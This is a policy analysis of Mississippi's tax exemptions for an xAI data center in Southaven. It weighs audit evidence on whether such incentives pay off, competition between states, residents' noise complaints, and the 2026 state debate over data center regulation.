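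The result is uncertain. An earlier Georgia study, from 2022, assumed that the exemption was responsible for 90% of data center activity, a figure from a 2019 Virginia study. The newer estimate uses much better data, but the drop from 90% to 30% in three years shows how much the result depends on the method. The newer estimate is also an average for a state where most data centers are around Atlanta, a fast-growing market with skilled builders and suppliers. Southaven had no such industry, although xAI had created its own cluster nearby.

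The auditors' findings on money are clearer:

| Georgia's exemption, fiscal year 2025 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| State tax forgone | $474.2 million |
| State tax regained from the extra activity | $41.5 million |
| Value added to the economy | over $1.2 billion |

Georgia's exemption may have enlarged the economy, but it returned only about nine cents in state tax for every dollar waived.

Supporters and critics can both cite this audit because value added is mostly wages and business income, and the state collects only a small part of it as tax revenue. The researchers estimated that if Georgia had collected the $474 million and spent it on public services, the spending would have added about $625 million to the economy, roughly half as much as the data centers did. These figures give a governor a case for the exemption as a way to grow the economy, but a much weaker case for it as a way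 to fund schools and police, at least through state taxes.

About four-fifths of the value added came from construction. Justice and Shepherd warn that the effect of a single data center falls sharply once construction ends, so a state has to keep attracting new projects to sustain the annual total.

Early coverage overstated the benefits. The auditors' first summary, released on December 24, 2025, credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. In January 2026 they cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641, and GPB (2026), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that they had not explained the error. The new figures are 30% of the old ones, after rounding. The first summary had evidently counted jobs from every data center in the state, including the 70% of data centers that would have come without the exemption.

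The full public cost is probably higher than $474.2 million, because that figure leaves out local sales tax and a separate exemption for computer equipment. The governor's budget office found that the two programs together saved companies more than $1 billion in state and local tax in the same year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026). The office expected that sum to nearly triple by 2027.

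If the 30% figure applied to xAI, Mississippi's state and local governments would, by the calculation above, lose an expected $69 million on each $1 billion of equipment. This is only an illustration, because a statewide average can't show what one company would have done.

Groups on each side tend to make an extreme assumption about whether incentives attract data centers. PwC's total includes taxes from data centers that would have come without incentives. Good Jobs First estimated that at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year to data center exemptions, but Justice and Shepherd note that the group appears to assume that no data center came because of the exemptions. Incentives very likely attracted some of the data centers but not all of them.

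### Speed and certainty

Cork attributed Mississippi's success to "speed, certainty and readiness", according to the Mississippi governor's office. This is the officials' most convincing explanation for xAI's choice. In their published remarks, Musk praised the "insane execution speed" of the company and the state, and Armstrong thanked Mississippi for its "responsiveness and cooperation", but neither mentioned taxes.

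Research on how companies choose sites supports Cork. According to Justice and Shepherd, the cost and availability of electricity matter most, since electricity makes up about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating costs. Companies usually consider incentives only once they have a short list of sites.

An early decision on the temporary turbines could have been worth more to xAI than the tax breaks. If $14 billion of equipment loses a fifth of its original value each year, it loses about $233 million a month. A delay of a little over four months, with the chips already bought but sitting idle, would then cost xAI as much as the sales tax exemption saves on the same equipment.

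But if speed won the project, the state may have waived more tax than it needed to, because a state that can offer speed should be able to ask for more in return. Reeves also promoted the state's speed to other companies in his *FY 2027 Executive Budget Recommendation*, where he wrote that Mississippi could help them "succeed in record time".

The project's speed also created legal uncertainty for xAI and gave residents little warning. State regulators let xAI start quickly by running its turbines without a permit, but a federal judge later rejected the legal basis for that decision. Shannon Samsa, who founded the Safe and Sound Coalition in Southaven, told lawmakers that no city or county agenda mentioned xAI until after officials had approved the project, according to the Star-Herald. The MDA's agenda named only MZX Tech, which is consistent with her complaint.

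### What other states offer

The MDA calls the tax incentive "the entry fee for a competition" that Mississippi did not design and "cannot sit out". There is some truth in this, since 38 states offer data center incentives. Mississippi would risk losing projects to other states if it ended its exemption alone, but not if they all ended theirs together.

In 2009, North Carolina and Virginia competed for an Apple data center. Justice and Shepherd write that when Apple seemed to prefer Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia then passed its own exemption to compete for later projects. The tax break probably helped North Carolina win, but the contest left both states with a lasting cost.

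The count of 38 states is weak evidence that Mississippi's terms are typical, because terms vary widely among those states. Tarczynska regards Mississippi's program as unusual because it also exempts income from tax. xAI's choice also differed from Apple's, because once xAI had committed to Memphis, Mississippi's relevant competitor was Tennessee, not 37 other states.

Competition across that border involves regulation as well as taxes. In September 2026, while Memphis was considering a moratorium on data centers, xAI was building less than a mile away in DeSoto County, according to The Daily Memphian's *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business*. A stricter rule in one city may just move construction to the next one. That is a good reason for regional cooperation, though it could also discourage each city from adopting stricter rules.

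States disagree about whether they must keep offering data center incentives. Florida limited its exemption to very large data centers in 2025, while Virginia extended its own from 2035 to 2050. In a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures, McWard (2026) listed some states discussing a possible repeal and others that might adopt an incentive for the first time, and noted that the cost was approaching $1 billion a year in some states. The governors of Illinois and Texas have had second thoughts about their own states' incentives. If those states withdraw from the competition, Mississippi can offer less and still compete.

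### How the debate changed during 2026

The opposition in Southaven began over noise rather than taxes. At the 6 January meeting, Samsa presented *Shut Down the Unpermitted xAI Power Plant in Southaven*, a petition for the plant's immediate shutdown with more than 700 signatures. At the same meeting, Jason Haley, who lived half a mile from the turbines, compared the sound to a jet engine on a runway.

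Musselwhite replied by citing his $60 million forecast and a $12.8 million plan to reduce the noise with an earth bank and evergreen trees. Samsa told the board that "not all money is good money". The whole county shares the revenue from the fee, but the neighbors get most of the noise.

An acoustics firm reported in March that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the normal background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance, according to Scientific American. Taylor Logsdon, a resident who helped form the coalition, told the magazine that she wasn't against AI or Musk. Samsa has said much the same, so officials who defend data centers in general are not really answering them.

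Meanwhile, state lawmakers were debating whether a data center's host county should keep nearly all of the revenue when the state had given up the sales tax. House Bill 1635, which died in committee, would have sent a state fund 80% of the local property tax that the largest projects paid above a certain level. Joey Deason, Madison County's economic development director, said the bill would cut the county's new annual revenue from an Amazon data center from $70 million to $20 million, Lin reported.

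In July the Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force heard from 19 speakers over two days. The legislature had created the task force in 2025, before the Southaven announcement, to study AI regulation (Mississippi AIR Task Force (2026)). Samsa was the only speaker who said she lived near one of the state's data centers, according to Our Tupelo's *AI task force ponders whether data centers need state regulations* (2026). The task force said it had contacted ten groups, but only she came.

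Most speakers wanted local governments to stay in charge. Cork said that noise and similar matters "should stay local". Local control can work when a city sets its conditions early. Clinton's mayor, Will Purdie, told the task force that Amazon had to connect to the power grid, recirculate its cooling water, and provide a bond to protect the city. Southaven had no data center ordinance, and the head of MDEQ said his agency had no authority over noise, so local control left residents there with little protection.

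Cork acknowledged that state law had "gaps" on companies that generate their own electricity, as xAI does. An executive at the utility Entergy said that a data center off the grid can't help lower other customers' rates. Officials often say that Amazon's projects help lower rates, but that claim didn't apply to xAI's power plant.

Andy Gipson, Mississippi's elected agriculture commissioner, warned about the financial risk on 20 July in *Data Centers, Circular Financing, Closed Loop Valuations and the AI Bubble* (2026), citing a major AI company that lost $6.4 billion in its AI business in 2025. Economic development officials had argued in February that the state would benefit even if AI growth slowed, according to Stribling (2026), in *Economic development officials say data center boom will still benefit MS*. Their argument holds for new buildings and power lines, which have other uses.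 But a slowdown would hurt Southaven's revenue, because the property tax fee depends heavily on xAI continuing to buy chips. Smith (2026), in *Slimantics*, a column in a Columbus newspaper, proposed requiring companies to stay for 20 years, a requirement that does not appear in the public terms of the xAI deal.

Late that month the Mississippi Development Authority gave Lin its "entry fee" defense of the tax breaks. Officials who had celebrated a record investment in January now had to explain why the state needed to offer tax breaks at all.

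The pressure grew in the autumn. *Southaven mayor, board review budget, development projects, and community updates* (DeSoto County News, 2026) reported that Southaven had hired or consulted acoustical engineers and that xAI had prepared a public relations campaign about its data centers. In the November elections, voters around the country opposed data center expansion in 52 of 53 ballot measures, by Fortune's count. *AI Data Centers Took a Beating in the Midterm Elections* (Levy, 2026) reported that many of the Democrats who won had promised to restrict data centers.

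Two weeks later, Reeves made a broader case in an interview with Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *Mississippi gov. says AI infrastructure messaging went sour*). He said Americans had lost sight of how much they rely on data centers, for instance when they use GPS on their phones. This is a fair answer to people who oppose all data centers, but it has little to do with a building that xAI uses for Grok, and it doesn't show that such a building needs a tax exemption.

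He also called data centers important to national security, saying he took the federal defense and justice departments "at their word". The federal government has a legitimate interest in AI, but if the benefit is national, it is hard to see why Mississippi's taxpayers should bear so much of the cost.

Reeves then claimed there was "no doubt" that foreign adversaries were using social media to make data centers unpopular. Rogelberg reported that supporters of this theory have offered little evidence. Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, had told Fortune earlier in the year that anyone who doubted the opposition was real should go to a town hall. In Southaven, Haley and Samsa had spoken to the aldermen in person before Reeves announced the project.

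Reeves said he took residents' concerns seriously and suggested that putting data centers in industrial parks could solve problems with water and noise. But Musselwhite says xAI's Southaven land is in an industrial zone, and people half a mile away say the turbines keep them awake.

In December, Musselwhite offered more practical help, announcing a 64-foot wall and a large cut in the number of turbines. Neither measure changes the tax terms. The task force still has to make its recommendations before the 2027 legislative session.
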